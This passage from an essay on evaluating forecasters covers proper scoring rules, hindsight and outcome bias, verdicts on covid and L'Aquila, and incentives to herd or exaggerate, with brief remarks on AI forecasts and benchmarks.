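Average error is also a flawed measure of ability. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts appeared to have very heavy tails, so a few enormous errors can keep the average from stabilizing as more forecasts are added. The analyst who missed by 41.5% on average may have forecast badly throughout, or he may have made a few enormous errors. An economist who copied the average prediction in every survey would look fairly accurate by this measure but would contribute nothing, like the guard in Alexander's story who always says it is the wind.

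Denrell and Fang's main result is still plausible, because the arithmetic of overreaction doesn't depend on their data. But the survey can't show how common overreaction is among people who warn of much larger events.

### What a single surprise is worth

A surprise is some evidence about forecasters who stated probabilities, but one event favours a 10% forecast over a 3% forecast by only 3.3 to 1, and about sixteen non-events cancel that out. If 3% is correct for every outbreak, it would take about 80 outbreaks, on average, to favour the forecaster who says 3% by 20 to 1. It takes far fewer to discredit someone who always says 90%. One calamity favours him over a forecaster who says 2% by 45 to 1, but each harmless outbreak favours the other forecaster by almost 10 to 1, so two harmless outbreaks more than cancel his lead. He stays ahead only if people count the calamity and leave out the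 harmless outbreaks.

A surprise is also weak evidence that the people who thought it unlikely judged badly. Denrell gives the example of those who thought Elvis Presley and the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. The information available at the time probably supported their judgment, since most young musicians don't become the most popular in the world. An admirer who predicted that the Beatles would outsell everyone would have been right without having good grounds for the prediction.

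It can be reasonable to be more impressed by a correct prediction of something rare. McKenzie and Amin asked students to imagine two classmates who both claimed to be unusually good at predicting events and made predictions about the next person to walk into the room. The results suggested that people consider how rare a predicted event is, and McKenzie and Amin point out that Bayes' rule can justify this. If one classmate predicts a woman in jeans and the other a man on crutches, a correct guess by the second deserves more credit.

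But the students knew there were two predictors, and both made their predictions before the door opened. The public usually hears about a successful predictor after the event and doesn't know how many others tried. If a thousand commentators each predict a different upheaval, and each upheaval has a 2% chance of happening, about twenty will be right by luck alone, and journalists will interview those twenty.

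Some forecasters choose probabilities they can defend whatever happens. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes a "40 Per Cent Rule", which the economist Nouriel Roubini had used the previous October for the chance of a second American recession. A forecaster who says 40% can claim to have warned people if the event happens, and can point out that he thought it unlikely if it doesn't. There is nothing wrong with 40% as a forecast, but the trick works only on people who don't score it properly, because anyone who does will give it modest credit or blame either way.

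### When a bold call is good evidence

Roubini is a harder case than Sohn. In 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, an oil shock and a nasty recession. According to Keohane, an economist in the audience later said that Roubini had sounded like a madman in 2006 and was a prophet when he returned the following year.

Keohane is unimpressed and lists Roubini's later misses. In October 2008 Roubini expected hundreds of hedge funds to fail and the government to close the markets for a week or two, which didn't happen. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115. These misses are bad, but Keohane, a journalist, chose them to make a point, just as Roubini's admirers chose the speech,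 and neither selection covers his full forecasting record.

FT Alphaville had read Roubini's speech and was impressed by the argument as well as the result. Roubini had explained how a fall in house prices would spread to the rest of the financial system, which is a good reason to give him more credit than Sohn. A forecaster who sets out a mechanism in advance is less likely to be right by accident, because each step could fail to happen. If an earthquake or a war had caused the recession, Roubini would have had the right outcome and the wrong explanation, and nobody should have been impressed. Sohn's inference from expensive jeans to national inflation had few steps that anyone could check, and it would have sounded equally convincing in a year when he was wrong.

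FT Alphaville goes further and says that the speech would have been useful even if Roubini had been wrong about the severity of the recession. It quotes a similar defence of Meredith Whitney, an analyst who had predicted widespread defaults on municipal debt. According to that defence, the whole country now knew that its towns and cities were short of money, whether or not she was right. That may be a good reason to read Whitney, but it can't be evidence that she forecasts well, because it would hold just as well if none of the defaults occurred.

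A forecaster's false alarms matter at least as much as the hit. How many are acceptable depends on what the forecaster claimed. When someone gives events a 10% chance, about nine in ten should not happen, while someone who says flatly that a crash is coming this year should almost never be wrong. Checking either forecaster requires a record of all their warnings, including the forgotten ones. Keohane quotes the economist Edgar Fiedler's joke advice to his colleagues, "If you must forecast, forecast often", which works when the audience doesn't count the misses.

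Several correct bold predictions are much better evidence of skill than one. Suppose one commentator in a hundred has insight and gets half of her bold predictions right, while the rest get 5% of theirs right. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that a commentator has insight by ten.

| Known record | Chance of real insight |
|---|---|
| One hit | 9% |
| Two hits | 50% |
| Three hits | 91% |
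| Two hits and three misses | 13% |

Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be luck than skill. With these figures, two hits alone make luck and skill equally likely, and a few misses make skill much less likely. He is therefore probably right about most people with two famous successes, but he would be wrong about someone with three hits and no misses.

The hits also have to be independent. A housing bust, a wave of bank failures and a recession in 2008 were largely one event, and someone who foresaw all three deserves little more credit than someone who foresaw the first and understood how it would spread. The same may be true of someone who correctly predicted results on several AI benchmarks.

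Repeated success across many separate questions is the strongest evidence of skill we have. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book about the superforecasters, reports that accuracy in one year of the tournament correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. If the rankings had been due to luck, hardly any would have. Sohn's three rankings of 49th, 43rd and first look much more like luck. The superforecasters' record is still only indirect evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters, because few of the tournament's questions were about long shots. Pandemics are too rare for anyone to build up a comparable record of predicting them.

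### Scores weighted towards extremes

People who care mainly about disasters may still want a score that reflects this. The obvious method is to give disasters more weight, but that brings the dilemma back. If a forecaster believes the probability is p, and an event counts w times as much as a non-event, she gets her best expected Brier score by announcing

$$x=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

If she believes the chance of a calamity is 2%, and a calamity counts 49 times as much as a harmless outbreak, she should announce 50%. In the limiting case, where only calamities count, w is infinite and she should always announce 100%.

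Lerch and colleagues discuss a better method, which gives the weight to thresholds instead of outcomes. The forecaster states a whole probability distribution, for example for the number of deaths. That distribution implies a probability for every yes-or-no question of the form "will there be at most z deaths?", and each answer has a Brier score. The threshold-weighted score adds them up:

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

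Here F(z) is the forecast probability of at most z deaths, y is the actual number, and the term in bold is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) sets how much each threshold matters, and the organisers choose it before they know the outcome. The score includes every outbreak, even the harmless ones. An honest forecast gives the best expected score at each threshold, so it gives the best expected total whatever the weights are.

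The weights matter when forecasters are good at different things. Suppose lower scores are better, and Anna averages 0.05 when forecasting whether outbreaks will kill more than a thousand people and 0.02 when forecasting whether they will kill more than a million, while Ben averages 0.09 and 0.01. With equal weights, Anna's total is better, 0.07 against 0.10. If the higher threshold counts ten times as much, Ben's is better, 0.19 against 0.25. A health ministry that worries mainly about the largest outbreaks should prefer Ben. Neither forecaster could have improved their expected score by exaggerating.

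In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, where lower scores are better, this method ranked the forecasters correctly. When they scored whole distributions but looked only at the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist still beat the perfect forecaster, with 0.79 against 0.96. When they used all the outcomes and gave weight only to thresholds in the top 5%, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. The unconditional forecaster, who knew nothing about individual cases, scored 0.019, so the weighted score heavily penalized the extremist's exaggeration but barely separated the unconditional forecaster from the perfect one.

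It also needs more information than most forecasters provide. The superforecasters gave a probability for only one threshold, a 3% chance of more than 200,000 covid cases, and a commentator who says "this could be very bad" doesn't specify a threshold at all. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the existing methods to forecasts that consist of a single number, such as 12,000 deaths.

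The most serious limit is the shortage of extreme events. If no outcome reaches the thresholds that count towards the score, the best score goes to the forecaster who thought reaching them least likely, even if that forecast was badly wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than ten million people is 0.2%. There is a 90% chance that none will occur in fifty years, and if none does, a forecaster who said 0% every year will score better than one who gave the correct figure. Lerch and colleagues saw the same problem when they drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast that partly allowed for the heavy tail with one that used a bell curve. As they moved the threshold further out, their tests favoured the bell curve more often.

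This is a problem for using a weighted score to settle Taleb's dispute with the superforecasters. The more the organisers focus the score on the enormous events he cares about, the longer a forecaster who ignores those events can expect to stay ahead.

An unweighted logarithmic score often does as well as a weighted one, or better. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the difference between two forecasters' total penalties is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. This is the same ratio that favours a 10% forecast over a 3% forecast by 3.3 to 1 when the event happens. A theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson says that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test is better at identifying it than one based on this ratio. In one of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests that used the unweighted score picked out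 the correct forecast much more often than tests that concentrated on the far tail, because they also used information from ordinary outcomes.

The theorem applies only when one of the forecasts is correct, which is rarely the case for pandemics. A forecaster who predicts ordinary outbreaks very well may also predict the largest ones very badly, in which case her record on ordinary outbreaks will make her look better than she is. But ordinary outbreaks happen often enough to show within a few years whether she exaggerates, while judging her forecasts of the largest ones could take centuries.

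## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of those who missed it

Scoring forecasts may take centuries to show who can predict the largest epidemics, so in practice people judge forecasters and officials by looking back at a single disaster. Knowing how it ended can distort their verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the disaster seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even to someone who knows exactly how likely the bad result was.

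### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Research on hindsight bias grew out of the argument over Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff traces this research to a 1962 book by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, which showed how people came to blame the American naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

Fischhoff tested the idea on students in Israel (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper). They read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as fact, and for three of those groups the report was false.

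| Outcome | Probability from students told nothing | Probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff got similar results with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution after sharp reverses at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

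Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas win the fifth war, the judge can reasonably raise the estimate of their chances from 50% to 60%.

In a second experiment, he therefore asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. If they had managed this, the probabilities that the four groups gave to their reported outcomes would have added up to about 100%. They added up to 153% for one of the therapy patients, but only 105% for the Gurkha war. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than students who guessed without seeing a report.

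People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, if people believed a result had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may be surprised often in the future, because they underestimate how much they still have to learn.

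The effect is large enough to matter but too small to explain every claim that a disaster was obvious. In the first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and in the most extreme case multiplied them by 3.5. If the same were true of covid, a 3% chance would look like 6% to 10% in hindsight. Someone who remembers the pandemic as nearly certain either shows a much larger effect than Fischhoff measured or thought it very likely at the time.

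Attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians, although they found a small one, 0.12, when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study, since both also looked at depressive symptoms and describe their results in almost identical words.

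Studies with other designs also find hindsight bias, but not consistently. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it both when comparing groups and when comparing the same people's successive answers. But in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, even though their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. Rubin, who writes about research methods, quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who failed to find the bias in a test of how scientists see their own results and concluded that researchers had overestimated its generality. So a critic who calls a disaster foreseeable may be biased, but anyone who claims this needs separate evidence for it.

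### Good decisions that turn out badly

Hindsight bias can make a decision look worse by making the danger look more probable. To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probability and kept it fixed. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The operation was a good choice because he could expect 13.8 more years with it (92% of fifteen), compared with ten without it.

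Twenty students rated a decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They saw the same case at different points in a long questionnaire. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

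| Study and decision-maker | Rating if the operation succeeded | Rating if the patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect may have been smaller in the original study because many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In the later study, even the 44 people who said outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

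But only 44 people said so. Most participants thought that the outcome should count, so they were following a standard they accepted. Baron and Hershey would answer that the standard is wrong, because nobody can follow the advice to perform only the operations that will succeed. The same mistake leads people to give too much credit to those whose gambles turn out well. If covid had faded away in February 2020, many readers would have remembered Kelsey Piper's advice to stock up as alarmism, even though her reasons would have been just as good.

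### A flood and a jury

In a lawsuit, both biases can work in the same direction. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) presents a hypothetical case in which the city of Duluth had to decide whether to employ an operator for its new drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under the C/L rule in American negligence law, a precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

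The participants were 76 Stanford students. Some played members of a planning committee, who had to decide before any flood whether to hire the operator. The rest played jurors, who learned that the city had not hired the operator. They also learned that a barge and ice had become stuck under the bridge in its first winter, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. Both groups heard essentially the same testimony, and the judge told the jurors to consider only what the city could have known. Of the planners, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city responsible for not doing so.

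The judge also warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of those warned, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of the others. With about 25 people in each group, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the warning clearly didn't solve the problem. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the methods that had worked elsewhere made people state reasons for other outcomes, not just imagine those outcomes.

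The planners and jurors differed much less in their estimates of the probability than in their decisions. The averages Kamin and Rachlinski report imply a mean estimate of about 9% for the planners and 13% for the jurors. A four-point gap would rarely matter, but this one did because the legal threshold fell between the two estimates.

It would be hard to defend the jurors by saying that they had learned from the flood. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years. Even if it would have flooded in all five, the yearly rate would be 8.3%, and adding the year of the flood raises it only to 9.8%. But the planners may have been wrong too, since Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the jurors could have been closer to the truth, though for a bad reason.

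### When a harsh verdict is fair

Lawyers have sometimes applied these experiments too readily. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that an outcome can be good evidence of what other people knew, if they may have been in a position to know the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to say.

Suppose one factory manager in five ignores safety reports, and these careless managers have an accident in 10% of years, compared with 2% for careful ones. An accident then raises the chance that the manager was careless from 20% to 56%, so an investigator can suspect the manager without being biased. But once she has read the safety reports and the manager's replies, she should rely on them and give the accident much less weight. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, participants should have given the outcome no weight, because they already knew everything relevant that the physician knew.

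The best protection against hindsight is a record made by people who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff's first group of students provided one for the Gurkha war, and the dated forecasts of February 2020 provide one for covid. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 200,000 reported cases by 20 March, which is evidence against anyone who now says that total was obvious. But the longer-range forecasts on Metaculus, which included a 9% chance of a billion infections, support criticism of anyone who ruled out a pandemic.

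A good test of whether a criticism relies on hindsight is whether someone could have made it on the day. Some harsh verdicts pass that test and are fair. When Larry Kudlow called the virus contained, the government's own disease agency was telling families to prepare. When Vox answered "No" to the question of whether the virus would become a deadly pandemic, many specialists were worried, and two days later the New York Times reported that leading experts thought a pandemic likely. A critic could have faulted either statement on the day, without knowing how many people would later die.

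One earlier warning doesn't show that a disaster was foreseeable, because people warn of almost anything. Critics also have to show that the warning was better than the many that came to nothing, and that the person who ignored it could have known this.

### How people defend a miss

The experts in Tetlock's long study often had an explanation when a confident forecast failed. He lists their defences in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and some of them can be sound.

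An expert whose prediction failed might claim to have been almost right. Someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 50.6% to 49.4%. This is a good defence if the expert had given the separatists an even chance of winning, but a poor one if the expert had given them 95%, because a result that close is much more likely in an open race than when one side is nearly certain to win. The result also counts against anyone who had said that the separatists had no chance.

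The superforecasters' range of 100,000 to 200,000 covid cases was also almost right, since the count passed 200,000 only a day before the forecast period ended. But that doesn't excuse them for still giving the range an 86% chance with a week to go.

Experts also defend failed forecasts by saying that only the timing was off. The strength of this defence depends on how much of the forecast was about timing. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance each year, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without it, so five quiet years are only weak evidence that she was wrong. If she gives it a 50% chance each year, the chance of five quiet years is 3%, and she should admit that she was probably wrong.

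Others say they made the right mistake, because missing the danger would have been worse than a false alarm. This argument can justify a precaution, such as making a swine flu vaccine in 1976, but not an exaggerated forecast. It is most convincing from people who explained beforehand, as Tufekci did, why the precaution would be worth taking even if the disaster never came.

Kudlow defended himself by saying that virtually no one could have predicted how the virus spread. Tetlock found that experts, too, fell back on the idea that politics is hopelessly unpredictable. This defence also undermines the original statement, because if nobody could tell how the virus would spread, Kudlow had no grounds for calling it contained.

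### How one verdict shapes the next warning

Officials also learn from a harsh verdict on their predecessors which mistake to avoid. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused the American intelligence agencies of failing to connect the dots. In October 2002 the agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and critics accused the agencies of connecting dots that weren't there. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong".

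Blame for the first mistake may not have caused the second, since the agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and the government of 2002 was eager to hear of a threat. But in general, an inquiry that looks only at the latest mistake will push analysts from one kind of mistake to the other, because unless they become more skilful, they can catch more threats only by raising more false alarms.

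After the 2009 influenza pandemic, health authorities faced the opposite criticism, that they had overreacted. WHO declared the pandemic in June, and a 2010 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of spreading unjustified fear and wasting public money. British officials had planned for a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. As with Ebola, critics often treated a worst case as a forecast.

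The pandemic was also deadlier than it looked. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that it had killed about 284,000 people in its first year. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the history of the 1976 vaccination programme, chaired the review of WHO's response. His committee found no sign that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions. It did fault WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity, a criticism that would have been equally valid if millions had died.

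France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was ridiculed as a symbol of panic after most of the 94 million doses of vaccine she had ordered in 2009 went unused. The ridicule helped leave France short of surgical masks in early 2020, by which time the state's stockpile had fallen from about a billion to about 117 million. Few politicians would have wanted to defend the expense of a large stockpile after 2009, though budgets and changes in who was responsible for the masks also played a part.

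*COVID-19: Pandemic of Cognitive Biases* contrasts western authorities, who were accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, with places such as Taiwan, where memories of SARS encouraged an early response to covid. Neither experience was a good guide to a new virus. People who remembered SARS were better prepared partly because covid happened to be more like SARS than like swine flu.

An Italian court convicted six scientists and one official over reassurances given to residents of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) presents the conviction as an example of hindsight bias, in which the court claimed that they should have known more than they did. That description would be right if the court had punished them for failing to predict the earthquake, since nobody can predict one to within a few days.

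But the prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance after months of small tremors. They said they weren't asking for a prediction. Before the experts met, the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists reject that argument. Some families said they had stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because of such statements, although they would normally have slept outside after a strong tremor.

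The higher courts' decision to acquit the scientists and uphold the official's conviction therefore makes sense. They distinguished a failure to predict from an unfounded reassurance. By then, the first verdict may already have influenced other warnings. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, authorities in the Tuscan district of Garfagnana advised people to leave their homes overnight because of possible tremors, and no large earthquake came. Many Italians suspected that officials were protecting themselves. They may have been, but spending one night outdoors is also an easy precaution, and the lack of an earthquake doesn't show that the advice was a mistake.

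### Why verdicts on covid still conflict

Verdicts on Covid conflict, even though the evidence seems to include everything a fair verdict needs. There are dated warnings and daily death counts, and official inquiries have read ministers' private messages.

In November 2025 the UK Covid Inquiry found that the governments of the United Kingdom had done "too little, too late", and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of the first wave's total.

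The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee point out in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that pandemic plans written before 2020 doubted that measures such as prolonged closures would work and warned of the harm they could do. In their view, governments abandoned those plans without weighing that harm, and universities, journalists and health officials treated reasonable dissent as dangerous. They also found that, before vaccines arrived, American states with stricter measures did not have clearly lower death rates.

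These two verdicts conflict less than they appear to. The inquiry thought that earlier and milder restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, and Macedo and Lee could accept that February was wasted. They disagree mainly about how much of the loss a lockdown prevented and how much harm it did, which are e and C in the rule for when a precaution is worth taking. Neither can be read from a death count, because measuring them requires an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy.

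That is difficult because people change their behaviour without orders. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* acknowledges that its author expected too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns, not foreseeing how many people would stay at home once they read about crowded hospitals. If people would have stayed at home anyway, lockdowns saved fewer lives than their supporters think and did less economic damage than their critics think. Comparing American states is also difficult because states with bad outbreaks had more reason to impose strict rules.

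The inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths could also mislead people about blame. It is an estimate of how many deaths a week's delay caused, and it doesn't show whether ministers should have known better. The inquiry's stronger evidence on this is what officials had told ministers by the end of January and how slowly ministers responded. Criticism of their delay would still have been fair if the virus had unexpectedly died out in March and the delay had done no harm.

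We can't rely on people's memories either. *Learning from the past* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) summarises research showing that the division between vaccinated and unvaccinated people has distorted memories of the pandemic. The original studies covered 10,776 people in 11 countries. People who identified strongly as vaccinated or unvaccinated misremembered, in opposite directions, how much risk they had felt. Explaining the problem to them did not help, but large payments for accuracy partly did. Memories with no obvious political use also shifted. *Experience and memory of time and emotions* reports that, two years after the first lockdown, people remembered less boredom and better sleep than they had reported at the time.

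The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that authors with more hindsight bias wrote more distorted articles, and that reading these articles could increase readers' own bias. Someone who learns about February 2020 from a book written in 2025 may therefore find it harder to imagine not knowing what came next, even if every fact in the book is correct.

### Why both sides can claim to be right about AI

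Fischhoff could give his students four possible outcomes because people broadly agree on what counts as a victory or a stalemate. People have no agreed list of outcomes for AI, and no date by which the argument should be over. Matthews has already decided that his reasoning in 2015 was wrong, but nobody yet knows whether AI will be as dangerous as the people he met feared.

Forecasts about benchmarks are easy to score. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025, which was a bad miss. A sceptic can concede this, say that contests for schoolchildren were never what mattered, and cite the 56% of companies in PwC's survey that had seen no return from AI. An enthusiast can cite the olympiad and say that the returns will come later. Both are using real evidence, but it does little to vindicate either of them unless they said beforehand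 what would count against their view.

Some outcomes would prove both sides right. A commenter on the forum post about AI expected AI art to be clearly worse than the best human art, but so cheap that it would be everywhere. A sceptic who had said that machines would never equal great artists would then be right, and so would an enthusiast who had said that machines would transform commercial illustration.

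The post's author is unusually specific about what they missed. One surprise was that ChatGPT made so many people take the risks of AI seriously. Another was that companies would connect early general-purpose systems to the internet, when older discussions had spent much effort on whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer. The author wonders whether this only feels foreseeable because of hindsight bias, and sensibly answers that nobody could have been expected to describe today's language models before GPT-2, but that something like ChatGPT became foreseeable as a possibility at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

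A commenter then pointed out that he had discussed the second surprise in a 2015 paper with a co-author and again in a 2018 book chapter. He and his co-author had argued that companies would have financial reasons to release increasingly capable systems, whatever the risk. This is good evidence that the idea was available. But another commenter had bought the book and never reached the chapter, which shows that a published warning can be easy to find only for people who already know that it mattered.

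Later events will settle some of these arguments, but they will do little to settle the most important one. Suppose one person gives a 12% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 and another gives 1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to judge the forecasts. If we are still here in 2050, that favours the second person by only 1.125 to 1, so they will feel vindicated even though the evidence has hardly changed.

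### When a warning prevents the disaster

People may also judge a warning false because it worked, as with Ebola in 2014. Suppose an agency issues a hundred warnings, each giving a 10% chance of disaster if nobody acts, and people respond well enough to prevent four out of five disasters. Ten disasters would have happened, but only two do. A critic who sees disaster follow only 2% of the warnings will conclude that the agency exaggerates the risk fivefold, even though its warnings were accurate and prevented eight disasters.

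This tempts people who raised a false alarm to claim that they prevented the disaster. One way to check their claim is to ask whether the response came early enough to matter. The Ebola response did, but the 1976 swine flu vaccine came too late to explain why there was no pandemic.

Another way to check a warning is to look at places that ignored it. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the new year as 1900, and few serious failures followed. Countries that did far less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired.

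For AI, that second check may be unavailable. If a company holds back a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, sceptics will say the danger was imaginary, and the company will say its caution worked. To find out who was right, they would need to see what happened when someone else released a similar model without the same precautions.

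## Ways to hold forecasters and commentators to account

Nobody scores most commentators' predictions, but audiences and employers still reward some habits and punish others. Kelsey Piper wrote in an article of 6 February 2020 that the new coronavirus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but at about the same time she was telling her family to plan for quarantine. In late March, according to Zucker, she wrote on Twitter that her private judgement had been better than her published one. She had held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials, who were still calling the risk low.

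Aaronson made a similar admission that spring, when he apologised to a friend whose mother had fallen ill and blamed his failure to warn people on his fear of being jeered at. Both writers were looking back after the disaster, when having worried early made them look good. But Piper's family could confirm what she told them, and neither writer gains much by admitting they were timid.

### Why people follow the crowd or exaggerate

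Piper's caution made sense for her career. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explain why with a model of managers who care about looking competent. Competent managers tend to see the same evidence and so tend to agree, while incompetent ones make unrelated mistakes, which makes disagreeing with a colleague look bad in itself.

A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all commentators are competent. The competent ones all reach the same conclusion, which is right 80% of the time, and the others toss a coin. Two commentators speak in turn, and the audience assumes both are giving their honest opinions. The table shows how confident the audience should then be that the second is competent.

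| | First commentator was right | First commentator was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Agreeing with the first commentator leaves the second with a reputation of 65% instead of 13% if the first is right, and 46% instead of 53% if the first is wrong. She therefore does better by agreeing unless she thinks the first has less than about a 12% chance of being right, so she often has a reason to repeat an opinion that her own evidence contradicts. When she does, the audience hears two opinions but learns only what the first commentator knew. Keynes described the same incentive in 1936, writing that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

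People who make a living from attention have an incentive to sound certain. Zucker cites Tetlock's long study, in which the more famous experts made less accurate predictions, and suggests that social media now rewards confidence faster than television did. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take crisp, strong positions that leave no room for doubt. Writers who do this get more attention each time, until the opinion becomes a personal brand that they can't easily give up. Luu thinks the pressure is real but that writers can resist it, since the programmer Simon Willison has built a very large audience without writing this way.

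Which incentive is stronger probably depends on what a person has to lose. A reporter at a large outlet can damage her career by being wrong when her peers are not, while an unknown newsletter writer risks little by making a wild prediction and may become famous if it comes true.

### Tournaments

A tournament removes the incentives to exaggerate and to follow the crowd, because everyone answers the same dated questions and is scored with a proper scoring rule. People who habitually exaggerate lose points on all the events that don't happen. The scores can also expose people who follow the crowd, but only if somebody compares their scores with the crowd's.

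A prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate again. Suppose a hundred entrants all believe an event has a 10% chance. If everyone says 10%, each has a one in a hundred chance of winning the tie-break. If one entrant says 11% while the others say 10%, that entrant wins outright whenever the event happens, which is one time in ten. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking many questions and paying people according to their scores instead of their ranks.

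Entrants can also copy market forecasts. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and shows entrants a recent market price for each of these. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who submitted that price would score 70.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had submitted the price unchanged.

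As of August 2026, 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested had done significantly worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi, which scored 76.6, and the superforecasters' median, which scored 75.6, came closest. The institute announced in July that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected that the human forecasts all came from a single round in July 2024.

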